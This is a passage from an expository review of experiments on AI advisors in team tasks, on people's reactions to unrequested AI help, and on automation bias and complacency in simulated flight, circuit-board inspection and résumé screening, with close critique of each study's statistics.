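Only 15 teams had no advisor, so that group could have been unusually strong or weak by chance. In *TRIBE*, Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues (2026) looked for such an imbalance in the transcripts of 222 missions by 111 teams. Their software sorted the missions into eight clusters by the topics players discussed. Average scores ranged from 421 to 635 across the clusters, but the clusters explained only about 18.5% of the variation in scores.

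Teams without an advisor appeared to perform best. Of their 28 missions, 16 fell into the top three clusters and none into the worst. Teams advised by the University of Southern California's AI also had 28 missions, with 9 in the top three clusters and 4 in the worst. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues conclude that the unadvised group happened to contain better teams, and that the lack of advice did not cause the difference.

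Their evidence cannot fully support that conclusion, because the conversations took place while the advisors were sending messages. The same analysis found that communication changed over a mission in significantly different ways with each of the six AI advisors than with no advisor. The advice may have changed how the teams talked, in which case their conversations can't be used to measure how good the teams were before they received it.

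In the first tenth of each mission's transcript, which roughly matches a compulsory planning period, unadvised teams already had a 77% chance of being in one of the top three clusters, compared with about 58% to 67% for the other groups. This early gap is a better clue that teams were allocated unevenly, but half of these missions were the team's second, and by then most teams had already played with an advisor. Comparing the surveys that players completed before their first mission would be a fairer test.

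If the teams without an advisor were stronger, a simple comparison would understate the benefit of advice. That difference in strength would not explain why the few low-potential teams without an advisor did badly, because Bendell and colleagues compared teams of similar measured potential.

The transcripts also show little sign that AI advice generally led to better communication. After messages from five of the six AI advisors, teams moved to a lower-ranked cluster slightly more often than to a higher-ranked one. The exception was the University of Southern California's advisor. After its messages, teams moved up 32.5% of the time and down 20% of the time, but they had started from a weaker position and so had more room to improve.

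### Which messages went with better scores

An average effect can hide differences between kinds of advice. In *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023) sorted the AI advisors' messages by content. The table shows how each type's share of a team's messages correlated with the outcome of the team's second mission.

| Type of message | Example | Share of all messages | Mission score | Critical victims rescued | Regular victims rescued |
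|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Five stabilized victims need transport | 3.22% | 0.322 | 0.310 | 0.069 |
| Mission status update | Three minutes are left | 6.50% | 0.252 | 0.173 | 0.220 |
| Motivation | "Keep going! Do your best teamwork." | 30.20% | −0.241 | −0.261 | −0.038 |

Teams tended to score higher when a larger share of their messages gave information or status updates, and lower when a larger share offered encouragement. None of these relationships is strong; the largest, for information sharing, accounts for only about 10% of the variation in mission scores.

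Some advisors repeated the same messages many times. In one mission, an advisor sent "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times and "Great job adapting your behavior!" 11 times in 15 minutes. These two phrases alone amounted to about one message every 18 seconds while the players were trying to talk to one another. Williams and colleagues suggest that encouragement may have distracted players or seemed irrelevant to them.

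The correlations do not show that praise did harm, though that explanation is plausible. An advisor may say "keep going" because a team is falling behind, in which case the poor performance causes the encouragement. Need affected Delia's count of help in the same way.

Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2023) analysed the same experiment one advisor at a time in *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments*. For one advisor, teams that received a larger share of messages about using marker blocks placed fewer of them (r = −0.599). The researchers describe the messages as leading to less use. However, one message of this type told a player that they had just missed marking a room, so an advisor would send it only after a player failed to place a marker. Teams that neglected their markers would therefore get the most reminders, and the correlation could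 appear even if the reminders worked.

The correlation could also make praise look better than it was. One message congratulated a player for getting a victim to the triage area, and successful teams would receive more of those. The direction of the bias depends on what triggered the messages, and the analysis combined generic encouragement with praise for specific achievements.

Another difficulty is that the positive correlation for information and the negative one for encouragement may partly be the same finding counted twice, because both are based on percentages of the advisor's messages. Suppose an advisor sends ten messages, two of which contain useful information. If it then adds ten encouragements, the share of information falls from 20% to 10%, although the team has received the same information.

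Encouragement was also strongly correlated with the total number of messages (r = 0.905). It made up a larger share of messages for teams that received many of them, so its effect is hard to separate from that of frequent interruptions.

By contrast, the advisors rarely shared useful information. Only 3.22% of their 2,067 messages did so, or about 67 across the whole experiment, and many teams probably received none in their second mission. The correlation of 0.322 may therefore largely reflect which teams received any such message, which depended partly on their advisor.

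Looking at each advisor separately controls for differences between advisors. For one advisor, more encouragement was correlated with lower mission scores (r = −0.561), and for another, with fewer rescues of critical victims (r = −0.607). For a third, it was correlated with a shorter delay between finding victims and bringing them out. A shorter delay is not clearly good or bad, because well-coordinated teams sometimes gathered victims in one place and moved them together near the end.

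These figures look large partly because the groups were small. With 14 teams, a correlation must exceed about 0.53 in either direction to reach significance, so weaker ones went unreported. Bendell and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and warn that their lenient threshold increases the risk of false positives. Even with the same advisor, struggling teams may have received more encouragement. Randomising whether the advisor sends each encouragement would provide much better evidence.

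### Guidance volunteered and guidance requested

A separate experiment varied the number of messages directly. In *Communication Styles in Human-AI Teams Tasked with Urban Search and Rescue Missions*, Amresh, Cooke and Fouse (2023) had four three-person teams each play 24 rescue games over four weeks. For half of that time, under "push", a rule-based AI advisor sent guidance whenever certain conditions arose, such as a medic going 30 seconds without saving a victim. For the other half, under "pull", it sent guidance only when a player asked. Every team played under both, so differences in skill between teams could not explain a difference between push and pull.

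The advisor sent an average of 26.43 messages a game when it volunteered guidance and 6.84 when players had to ask. The proportion of messages that players followed did not differ significantly (p = 0.222), nor did the number of victims saved (p = 0.594). According to the paper's abstract, participants seemed to respond more to volunteered guidance, but this refers to the amount of guidance they followed rather than the proportion.

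If players followed about the same proportion of the guidance under both conditions, they acted on nearly four times as much when the advisor volunteered it, yet they saved no more victims. Ignored messages therefore cannot fully explain the result. Either the extra guidance helped little, or drawbacks such as interruptions offset its benefits.

Part of the reason may be that some advice is useful only once. Much of the guidance consisted of fixed rules, such as starting with an engineer and having a medic by the halfway point. A team that has played the same kind of mission a dozen times probably knows these rules already. Amresh and colleagues also report that, about halfway through the experiment, several teams refused to change a strategy they considered good enough. The study did not test what players had learned, so this explanation is a guess.

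The experiment had only four teams, too few to establish that volunteered and requested guidance work equally well. The statistical tests also imply 149 observations, although four teams playing 24 games each would produce only 96. Either way, the same people played repeatedly, so the observations are not independent and provide less information than their number suggests. The experiment also had no condition without guidance, so it cannot show whether either form helped.

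An earlier phase of the project compared two ways of wording advice. A researcher pretending to be an AI gave 18 teams either commands, such as "go to the library", or information, such as that part of the map was still unexplored. Players acted on the information more often than the commands. Amresh and colleagues suggest that players might trust an advisor to know the state of the map without trusting it enough to obey its commands. Many of the players were also experienced at Minecraft and may have preferred their own judgment.

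This result fits the positive correlation for information sharing in Study 3, but it measures compliance, and players can appear to comply without changing what they do. A player told that more of the map needs exploring can seem to follow the advice just by continuing to search, whereas a command to go to a particular room is much easier to disobey.

### Ratings of the advisors in Study 4

ASIST's Study 4 replaced rescue with bomb disposal and introduced two new AI advisors. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,095 missions by teams of three drawn from 276 people. Players disarmed each bomb by using coloured tools in the right sequence. Each player could carry at most two of the three colours, so some bombs required a teammate's help within 15 seconds of the first step.

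After each mission, players rated their team and their advisor. Bendell and colleagues calculated that a team's score could explain between 33% and 76% of the relationship between the team's potential and players' ratings of their own team. The score could explain at most 14% of the relationship between potential and ratings of the advisor, and none of the effects for advisor ratings was statistically significant.

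This held even for the statement "The advisor's recommendations improved our team score", where the actual score accounted for less than 1% of the additional variation in agreement. Bendell and colleagues suggest that players may not have seen the advisor as part of the team, and so did not credit it for success or blame it for failure.

Players may have judged the advisors accurately despite this result. The statement they rated is about the advisor's contribution, and a team can score highly with useless advice or poorly with good advice. If the advisors made little difference, even accurate ratings would have little to do with the score. To check the ratings' accuracy, researchers would need to know how each team would have done without its advisor.

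Bendell and colleagues found no clear performance benefit over what one might expect from human-only teams, although performance was not their main subject. They saw signs that high-potential teams benefited from suggestions about sharing the workload, whereas in Study 3 the low-potential teams seemed to gain. The tasks, advisors and some measures of potential differed between the studies, but the conflicting results still make it hard to recommend AI advisors for either kind of team.

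The high-potential teams in Study 4 also rated their advisors as more trustworthy and dependable. This may be because they used the advice better, but it could equally be because they had a generally positive attitude or found the game's controls easier to use.

Players could return as often as they liked, and one took part in 131 missions. The advisors kept no record of earlier missions, so they were poorly suited to experienced players and could give them the same basic advice as beginners. Teams on their second to tenth mission together scored lower than both first-time teams and teams with more than ten missions together. Bendell and colleagues suggest that some players may have used early missions to experiment.

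Players may also have absorbed less of the advice because of how it appeared. It came in a pop-up box with a fixed choice of replies, sometimes while players were busy with a bomb. The researchers acknowledge that the messages could be intrusive, confusing or hard to take in at that moment.

### A drone advisor and a coach that improved performance

Two other experiments published in 2025 found that advice did improve performance. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025) built an advisor for a person supervising six simulated drones in a search for missing people. The drones flew and searched by themselves, but the operator had to check possible sightings, deal with malfunctions and adjust settings such as altitude. The drones' image recognition produced false alarms and missed people, so the operator's attention was important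 but limited.

The advisor recommended up to three actions at a time, which the operator could ignore. It chose these by predicting how each possible action would affect the rest of the mission. Barr and colleagues trained the prediction model on recordings of human operators and about 1,000 simulated missions with small changes to what the operators had done. This let the advisor consider actions that people seldom took unaided, such as changing how confident a drone had to be before reporting a sighting.

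Forty people took part in the project. One group worked without the advisor and provided data to train it, while the other completed missions both with and without it. Half of the second group started with the advisor and half without, so practice did not favour either condition overall. Barr and colleagues report that the advisor significantly improved performance.

In a preliminary version of the experiment, the advisor's messages appeared in a separate tab from the drones' alerts. Operators felt pressure to answer the alerts and often missed important advice. Before the main experiment, the researchers put both kinds of message in one tab and gave them different colours. Without that change, the advice might have seemed less useful simply because operators did not see it.

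The drone advisor also had more freedom than the ASIST advisors, which DARPA's rules limited to supporting teamwork. It could recommend the next action in the task itself. Its success is therefore evidence that good recommendations can help an overloaded operator, but it is weaker evidence about whether an AI can improve cooperation between people.

Socratic, an AI coach for teams, addresses cooperation more directly. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) tested it with two-person teams on two simulated tasks. Each member could see only part of the surroundings, while the coach could see everything. It had learned from earlier teams how people's actions related to their intentions, and used this to estimate what each member was trying to do.

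Socratic stepped in when the two members' plans seemed incompatible, such as when one person was heading for a job that needed both of them while the other had started something else. It prompted them to pause and think about their plans, and suggested a better plan. Its wider view gave it information that neither person had, and it prompted them while they could still change course.

In a randomized controlled trial, the AI coach Socratic significantly improved team performance with few interventions. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence that advice can help than the correlations from Study 3, where teams' own play influenced which messages they received. The trial does not show that the small number of messages caused the improvement, because Socratic also had better information and tasks simple enough for it to model people's intentions. Participants also rated Socratic as helpful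 and trustworthy, though these ratings alone could not have established that it worked.

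## Help that nobody asked for

Participants in the Socratic trial rated the coach as trustworthy even though it interrupted them uninvited. But in other experiments, people thought less of an AI that volunteered help than of one that helped on request.

Suppose the driver is reversing into a tight space when her assistant remarks that she is taking longer than usual and offers to park the car. The offer might save her time, but it breaks her concentration and implies that she parks badly, and accepting it would mean giving up the steering. Better timing would reduce the interruption, and a spoken hint would leave her in control, but she might still feel criticized.

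Unrequested help can come across as criticism. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, call the effect self-threat, a feeling of potential harm to one's positive sense of self. According to self-affirmation theory, people defend themselves against such threats, for example by rejecting the help or thinking less of the helper. According to social exchange theory, unrequested help also disrupts the ordinary give and take of favours, which requested help fits into.

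### An offer to take over the code

Diebel, Goutier and colleagues (2024), in *When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive*, asked 92 people to imagine writing code for a new software feature and taking longer than usual. In the scenario 45 of them read, they remember an AI agent called CoCreator and ask it to take over. In the scenario the other 47 read, CoCreator comments on how long they are taking and offers to take over. In both, they must type YES to hand over the task, and CoCreator shares the finished code without any review.

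Average satisfaction was 4.23 out of 7 for requested help and 3.14 for unrequested help. Participants also reported a greater loss of confidence in their own competence with unrequested help. Their ratings of statements such as "CoCreator makes me feel that I do things poorly" averaged 4.21, compared with 3.45 for requested help.

The evidence for lower satisfaction is stronger than the evidence for lower confidence. The means and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 1.8 points for the drop in satisfaction and −0.05 to 1.6 points for the drop in confidence. The drop in confidence is statistically significant only after adjustment for age, programming frequency and other characteristics.

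The study's regressions also allow a rough estimate of how much of the drop in satisfaction came from feeling less competent. Unrequested help raised the loss of confidence by 0.85 points, and each point of loss went with 0.28 points less satisfaction:

Through lost confidence: 0.85 × 0.28 = 0.24

By other routes: 1.08

Total drop: 0.24 + 1.08 = 1.32

Lost confidence therefore accounts for about 18% of the drop. Loss of control may explain some of the rest, because the person who asks for help chooses not to review the code, whereas CoCreator tells the person who did not ask that they will not be able to review it. Disliking an offer of code that nobody is allowed to check could reflect either good judgment or hurt pride.

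Unrequested help hurt confidence most among people who said they knew a lot about AI. Each point of self-rated AI knowledge increased this effect by 0.70 points. If Diebel and colleagues centred the knowledge score on its average, as their coefficients suggest, the effect was about 1.5 points for someone one point above average and 0.1 for someone one point below. One of the knowledge questions asked whether people were among the AI "experts" in their circle of friends, so high scorers may have had more pride at stake as well as knowing more about AI.

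Harari and Amir describe this result as depending on how much the AI knows, but the questionnaire asked about the user's knowledge. A separate experiment by Adam, Diebel and Goutier with 199 software developers does suggest that the agent's ability matters. They found that help initiated by an agent increased self-threat only if the agent was more competent than the user. This is a problem for designers, because help is most useful when it comes from an agent that is better at the task than the user.

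### Asking permission first

Harari and Amir tested whether people react differently to human and AI helpers. They asked 761 full-time workers in the United States to imagine preparing a client presentation with help from either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor.

| Help | Self-threat | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Requested from a colleague | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| Unrequested from a colleague | 2.83 | 5.46 |
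| Requested from ChatGPT | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| Unrequested from ChatGPT | 2.70 | 4.91 |

Help from both ChatGPT and the colleague was more threatening when participants had not asked for it, but the increase was three times as large for the colleague. ChatGPT's help was more threatening than the colleague's only when participants had asked for it. Participants were about as willing to accept unrequested help from the colleague as requested help from ChatGPT, even though the colleague's help threatened them more. Self-threat therefore cannot be the only factor in whether people accept help.

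A second experiment, with 571 workers, tested the common idea that an assistant should ask before acting. An imaginary PowerPoint assistant either waited for a request, offered to work on some ideas or presented a draft it had already made. Average self-threat was 2.47 for requested help, 2.93 for the offer and 2.84 for the draft. The offer and the draft did not differ significantly. An offer lets people decline, but it still suggests that they need help.

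These effects were modest. Average willingness to accept was 5.38 for requested help, 4.88 for the offer and 5.08 for the draft. Participants in all three scenario experiments reacted to a description of help without using it. Neither Harari and Amir nor Diebel and colleagues measured trust, so their results show that people like an uninvited helper less, but not whether they also trust it less.

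### An agent that shot the player's enemies

In *Perceptions of the Helpfulness of Unexpected Agent Assistance*, Candon, Hsu and colleagues (2022) studied how people reacted to help they actually received. Their 186 participants played the video game Space Invaders alongside an agent. Players scored points for destroying enemies on the left of the screen, and the agent scored points for those on the right. Nobody told the players that they and the agent could help each other, or that the agent would help them.

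Each person played twice. In one game, the agent helped early, crossing to the player's side (the left) twice before it had destroyed all the enemies on its own side. In the other, it helped late, crossing only after it had destroyed them all. Only the player earned points for enemies the agent shot on the player's side.

Players rated the late helper as more helpful (4.64 against 4.23 out of 7), more competent (5.13 against 4.48) and less annoying (2.77 against 3.61). Among all players, ratings of helpfulness had almost no correlation with how many of their enemies the agent shot (r = −.06) or with their final score (r = .02). They were much more closely related to whether players liked the agent's behaviour (r = .63).

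The near-zero correlation does not prove that useful help goes unappreciated. Candon and colleagues excluded 141 people whose slow internet connections had kept the agent from shooting any of their enemies in at least one game. This was reasonable, but it removed the cases with no help at all, which made a correlation harder to detect. Slow players may also have received more help, since the agent's first early visit lasted until half of the player's enemies were gone. And players did not find the game difficult, so many may have had little use for a helper.

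Players also had a practical reason to prefer late help. The game ended if any enemy reached the bottom of the screen, and an agent that left its own side early let the enemies there keep advancing. Candon and colleagues suggest that an agent that stayed on its own side longer may have reduced the player's stress. Expectations seem to have mattered too. Players who met the early helper first rated it 3.99 and the late helper 5.00, but those who met the late helper first did not rate the two significantly differently.

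Players interpreted the same behaviour differently. After the early helper came over, 129 players shot at least one of its enemies. Of these, 83 said they had helped the agent, 35 said they had not and 11 were unsure. One explained that it "felt only right" to return the favour. Another wrote, "It was competition so why should I help them", and three described the agent as an adversary. Only 12 of the 83 gave reciprocity as their reason, while 25 said they had finished their own side.

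Whether players thought they were working with a human, a computer or an AI made no significant difference to how helpful they found the agent.

### True and false clues from a voice agent

The quality of the help had a much clearer effect in an experiment that measured trust. In *How voice and helpfulness shape perceptions in human–agent teams*, Westby, Radke and colleagues had 20 teams of three or four people solve a puzzle with seven milestones in 40 minutes. A voice agent called the Puzzle Master gave every team six clues at fixed times and could not respond to questions. Half the teams heard true clues and half heard false ones, such as that a rule was about the size of the gems when it was about the spaces between them. The voice was human for half of each group and robotic for the rest.

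With a robotic voice, true clues raised trust by 15.6 points on a questionnaire scored from 6 to 30, and perceived intelligence by 6.5 points on one scored from 5 to 25. Voice type had no significant effect on either. True clues had such a large effect on trust partly because several of the six trust statements were about the quality of the help, including whether the Puzzle Master "gave helpful clues". The ratings show that people could recognize bad clues by the end, but not how much each person had relied on them earlier.

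After 30 minutes, teams with true clues had solved 1.40 more milestones than teams with false clues, a significant difference, but after 40 minutes the difference was no longer significant. Westby and colleagues suggest that the misled teams may have learned to ignore the bad advice and then made progress.

The misled teams recovered little of the gap, which shrank only from 1.40 to 1.20 milestones. In the last ten minutes, the ten misled teams together solved just two more milestones than the other ten. The gap was no longer significant mainly because the standard error rose from 0.52 to 0.70. Had it stayed at 0.52, a gap of 1.20 would still have been significant. The 95% interval for the final gap runs from about −0.3 to 2.7 milestones, so the false clues may have done considerable lasting harm or none.

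Even the small narrowing may have had another cause. Three teams finished the puzzle, so if any of them had true clues, they could not extend their lead.

There is better evidence that teams learned to distrust the agent. Some solved a milestone before hearing a false clue about it, and others became sceptical after repeatedly failing to make the clues work. Westby and colleagues also saw several misled teams make rapid progress late. To show that ignoring the clues caused this, they would have needed to record when each team stopped using them and compare its progress before and after. They would also have needed a group without an agent to tell how much of the gap came from true clues helping and how much from false clues misleading.

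### Timing, acceptance and performance at work

*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) recorded 398 times an AI assistant offered programmers help they had not asked for. The programmers engaged with the help 53.3% of the time, found it disruptive 12.1% of the time and did not engage 34.7% of the time. They engaged most often after changing several lines of code (73.1%), writing a comment (69.2%) or running the program (66.7%). These moments often come at the end of a small piece of work, though programmers used comments for different purposes and the assistant sometimes misread what they wanted.

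Another approach is to withhold suggestions at certain moments. The system in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) does this when a programmer is typing rapidly, making frequent corrections or running into many errors. This should reduce interruptions, but a programmer who is running into many errors may also be the one who most needs help.

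Acceptance percentages are harder to interpret than they seem. The 34.7% in *Assistance or Disruption?* includes both help that programmers ignored and help they never noticed. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day field study, developers who had declined the AI's edits generally rejected its further proactive suggestions. One unwanted edit may have made them wary of later suggestions, or they may have been busy.

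Most developers in the field study thought the suggestions helped them finish tasks faster (66%) and more easily (60%). They also took significantly less time to interpret proactive suggestions than answers they had requested. However, the proactive suggestions contained more ready-to-use code, while developers often made requests to find information, which takes longer to read. Neither result shows that the developers completed more work or wrote better code.

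An experiment with 81 learners shows that engagement is a poor measure of performance. In *Should AI Ask First?* (2026), learners watched a 14-minute video about Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities, with an AI mentor. They exchanged an average of 10.5 messages with a mentor that started conversations and 2.9 with one that waited, but did not learn significantly more with the first. Volunteered guidance in the ASIST rescue teams similarly gave players more to act on but did not help them save more victims.

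But an assistant that helps only when asked will miss learners who would benefit from help. *Should AI Ask First?* (2026), the Technical University of Munich's summary of the mentoring study, notes that many learners underuse help and do not know when it would be useful.

### When people welcomed unrequested help

In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), writers who used an AI assistant for a week considered its timing good when the support matched what they were trying to do at that moment. They could choose in advance what kinds of support to receive, which in effect meant requesting help before they knew exactly when they would need it. They could then ignore a suggestion or explore it further. These choices gave them more control than the yes-or-no offer that Harari and Amir tested.

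People also seem to accept uninvited help more readily with tasks that matter less to their self-image. *Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks* (Goutier, Diebel and colleagues, 2024) found that proactive help increased self-threat more when the task was closely tied to the user's identity. For example, a novelist might accept uninvited corrections to her invoices more readily than corrections to her dialogue.

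How much the help leaves for the recipient to do may also matter. *The Right Support*, a dissertation on help between people, surveyed 1,163 students about imagined help and followed 99 employees for five weeks. Two key predictors of how help affected people's psychological needs were whether it was disempowering and whether the helper seemed to want to be kind or to make a good impression. If this also applies to AI, a hint about a bug would be better than CoCreator's offer to write everything without review.

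Harari and Amir propose gentler wording, such as offering "some ideas to build on your draft" instead of a finished replacement. They also suggest praising the user's work first, but they tested neither idea. Since unearned praise could make people overconfident, a test should measure the quality of their work as well as how they feel about the assistant.

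## Monitoring and inspection beside a reliable machine

People stop checking an assistant that is nearly always right, whereas they soon learn to ignore one that interrupts too often. Suppose the driver's assistant has warned her about every closed road for a year. She pays less attention to road signs, and on the day the assistant misses a closure, she misses it too. Her reliance on the assistant made her lose track of the road, whereas in Delia's rescue game, heavy use of help may have been a sign that players were already lost.

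In human-factors research, complacency means monitoring a machine too little, usually while busy with something else, and so missing its failures. Automation bias means treating a machine's prompt, or its silence, as a substitute for checking other information. It produces omission errors, in which a person misses an event because the machine did not signal it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong prompt although better information was available. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argue in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that the two problems overlap and that attention is central to both.

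### Flight and navigation experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people used a computer flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant, either low or high, for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

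After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine detected about 33% of its failures on average, compared with 82% in the alternating group. The alternating group did better than people with either a constantly good or a constantly bad routine. It would have fallen between them if people had simply matched their vigilance to how often the routine failed, so the routine's consistency seems to have mattered as well as its quality.

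When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. They were evidently able to see the failures, but in the main experiment they had too little attention to spare from steering and managing fuel.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when they passed points on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red zone. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and other instruments never were.

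The flights included 100 events. The aid gave a correct prompt on 88, no prompt on 6 and a wrong prompt on 6. The unaided group faced the same events with no prompts.

| Type of event | Number | Average correct with aid | Average correct without aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid prompted correctly | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| Aid was silent | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
| Aid prompted wrongly | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 | about −3.9 |
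| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

The aided group missed 41% of the events on which the aid was silent, against 3% for the unaided group. They also obeyed 65% of the wrong prompts. Only one participant resisted all six, and 23% obeyed every one. (The unaided figure for wrong prompts is what remains when the other two rows are subtracted from the total.)

The scoring slightly overstates how well the unaided group did. Any response to the six silent events counted as noticing, even a wrong one, whereas only the correct response counted on the 88 ordinary events. But the lenient rule applied to both groups, so it cannot explain why one missed so much more than the other.

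Even so, people did better overall with the aid. They averaged about 0.13 more correct responses with it on each event it handled properly and about 0.52 fewer on each event it got wrong. At those rates, the aid would stop being useful if it failed on roughly 20 events in 100, but it failed on 12. This assumes that people would behave the same way with a worse aid and that every event matters equally. The second assumption is a poor one in a cockpit, where missing an engine fire is much worse than answering a radio call late.

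The students over-relied on the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. They estimated that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and that about 82% of its prompts were correct, when about 94% were.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which experienced pilots received a false engine-fire message from the crew alert system. The researchers had reminded them that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Virtually all of the pilots shut down the engine, yet they later wrote that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire and that shutting down without other signs was less safe. In a separate study, 25% of pilots using paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed faults automatically.

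In the third experiment, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested what people understand after a machine has been making decisions for them. People did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions using stored rules. Their level of control ranged from full to none. Then the expert system failed, and they had to decide for themselves. Those with lower situation awareness took longer to decide, and those who had kept more control lost less awareness.

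The loss was mainly at level 2 of Endsley's scale, which is understanding what the information means. People could still report the basic facts about as well as those who worked manually. Endsley and Kiris attribute the loss to a shift from active to passive processing. For example, a driver who let the assistant choose every turn may remember passing the station and the hospital but be unable to work out which way is home.

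### How reliance reduces awareness

These experiments involve different failures. The participants in the flight simulation had other work to do and a routine that did the monitoring, so the simplest explanation is that they looked at the instruments less. Endsley and Kiris's participants took in the information but did less with it. A person who accepts a suggested route doesn't have to compare distances and delays, as they would when choosing one.

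An aid's silence adds another difficulty, because it looks like information. Skitka's numbers show why people find it convincing. The eight flights lasted 4,000 seconds in total, or 400 periods of ten seconds, and a gauge that nobody responded to went back to normal after ten seconds. If each of the 100 events took up one period, the chance of an event in any given period was 25%. The aid was silent in the 300 periods with no event and in 6 with one. After hearing nothing, a participant therefore faced a much lower chance:

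Chance of an event, given silence = 6 / (300 + 6) ≈ 2%

Assuming that silence meant all was well was correct about 98% of the time, and the exceptions were the occasions when only the participant could act.

Obedience to wrong prompts needs a further explanation, since a prompt gives people a reason to look at the gauge it mentions. Aviation Today reports Skitka's view that people like to take shortcuts, and also describes computers as authority figures that people tend to obey. People may also feel less responsible when they share a task. In the NASA report, participants who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility tended to obey more wrong prompts (r = .66) and miss more events that the aid did not flag (r = .44). However, they answered the questions about responsibility after the flights, so those who had relied on the aid may have adopted that view to explain their behavior.

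In the report's table of correlations, participants who estimated that the aid gave more bad prompts obeyed fewer of them (r = −.44), although the report's text describes the opposite relationship. If the table is right, suspicion may have kept people from obeying bad prompts. But the low estimates could equally have come from people who obeyed without checking and so never found out that the prompts were wrong.

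Adding a second person did not help. In a follow-up experiment, Skitka compared 48 people working alone with 48 crews of two. Across both groups, they missed an average of 1.85 of six silent events and obeyed 3.25 of six wrong prompts, with no significant difference between individuals and pairs. The second crew member had to work through 75 multiplication problems as well as monitor, so both people were busy, as real co-pilots often are.

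In the same experiment, telling participants that they must verify every prompt made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to the prompts. Participants who learned about the two kinds of error obeyed 2.59 wrong prompts, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. They missed just as many events when the aid gave no prompt, perhaps because people remember a warning about bad prompts more easily when a prompt appears. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Participants who learned about the errors did still obey 43% of wrong prompts, but the conclusion understates the effect of that training, which reduced the number obeyed by about a third.

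### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

A person can look at something and still miss it. The flight experiments could not detect this because they recorded only responses. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, measured looking and finding separately. They studied whether social loafing, putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone, also happens with a robot partner.

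Forty-two people searched pictures of circuit boards for manufacturing defects. Half worked alone, and the other half received boards on which a reliable but imperfect robot had already marked the defects it found. The pictures were blurred, and participants had to move a mouse over each part of a board to see it clearly, so the researchers could record how much of each board people examined and how long they spent on it.

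The two groups searched similar areas for similar lengths of time and rated their effort about equally. But of the defects the robot missed, people working with it found an average of 3.30, while those working alone found 4.23. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people working with the robot looked at defects without noticing them. A factory that checked only whether its inspectors uncovered every part of the board would not have detected this problem.

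Social loafing is one explanation, but the robot also changed the task. People working after the robot had few defects left to find, while people working alone came across them regularly. People tend to miss targets more often when targets are rare, even when they work alone. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give solo inspectors boards with equally few defects. If these inspectors missed as many as the people working with the robot, rarity alone could explain the result.

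What a factory should do depends on why inspectors miss defects. If they are loafing, making each inspector individually accountable might help. If they miss defects because defects are rare, accountability may do less good than occasionally slipping in a board with a known fault.

Research on human partners suggests that a partner's quality affects how hard people work. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (2024) cites earlier experiments that found no loafing beside a moderately reliable partner, and some in which people worked harder to make up for a poor one. In the paper's experiment, second inspectors therefore received the marks of a scripted, highly reliable first inspector, to make loafing more likely.

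### Recruiters with better and worse AI

If people work harder beside a poor partner, a worse AI might produce a better team. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, modelled this possibility mathematically and tested it with 181 professional recruiters, who each judged applicants' mathematical ability from 44 résumés. A random subset of the recruiters received recommendations from an AI, whose quality varied. Collins (2024) explains in *Human-AI collaboration* that the data came from an international test of adult skills, so the researcher could check the recruiters' answers against real scores.

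In Dell'Acqua's model, a better AI gives people less reason to make an effort. A made-up example shows how this can lower the team's accuracy. Suppose a recruiter who reads a résumé carefully corrects 60% of the AI's mistakes and never spoils a right answer. With an AI that is right on 75 of 100 résumés, careful reading fixes 25 × 0.60 = 15 mistakes. With one that is right on 85, it fixes only 15 × 0.60 = 9. If the recruiter thinks careful reading is worthwhile only when it fixes at least 12 mistakes per 100, the results are:

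Weaker AI, read carefully: 75 + 15 = 90

Better AI, accepted without reading: 85

The recruiter's choice is reasonable given how she values her time, but her employer loses five good decisions and might be willing to pay for the extra reading.

According to a Big Think account of the experiment, recruiters with the better AI made worse decisions than those with the weaker one. They spent less time and effort on each résumé, followed the recommendations blindly and did not improve with practice. Recruiters with the weaker AI stayed more alert and became better at working with it.

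These recruiters looked less, but the inspectors in Cymek and colleagues' study looked for as long as people working alone. The difference may be due to the tasks. A recruiter can give an answer without reading most of a résumé, while the inspectors may have moved the mouse over the whole board out of habit, without paying much attention.

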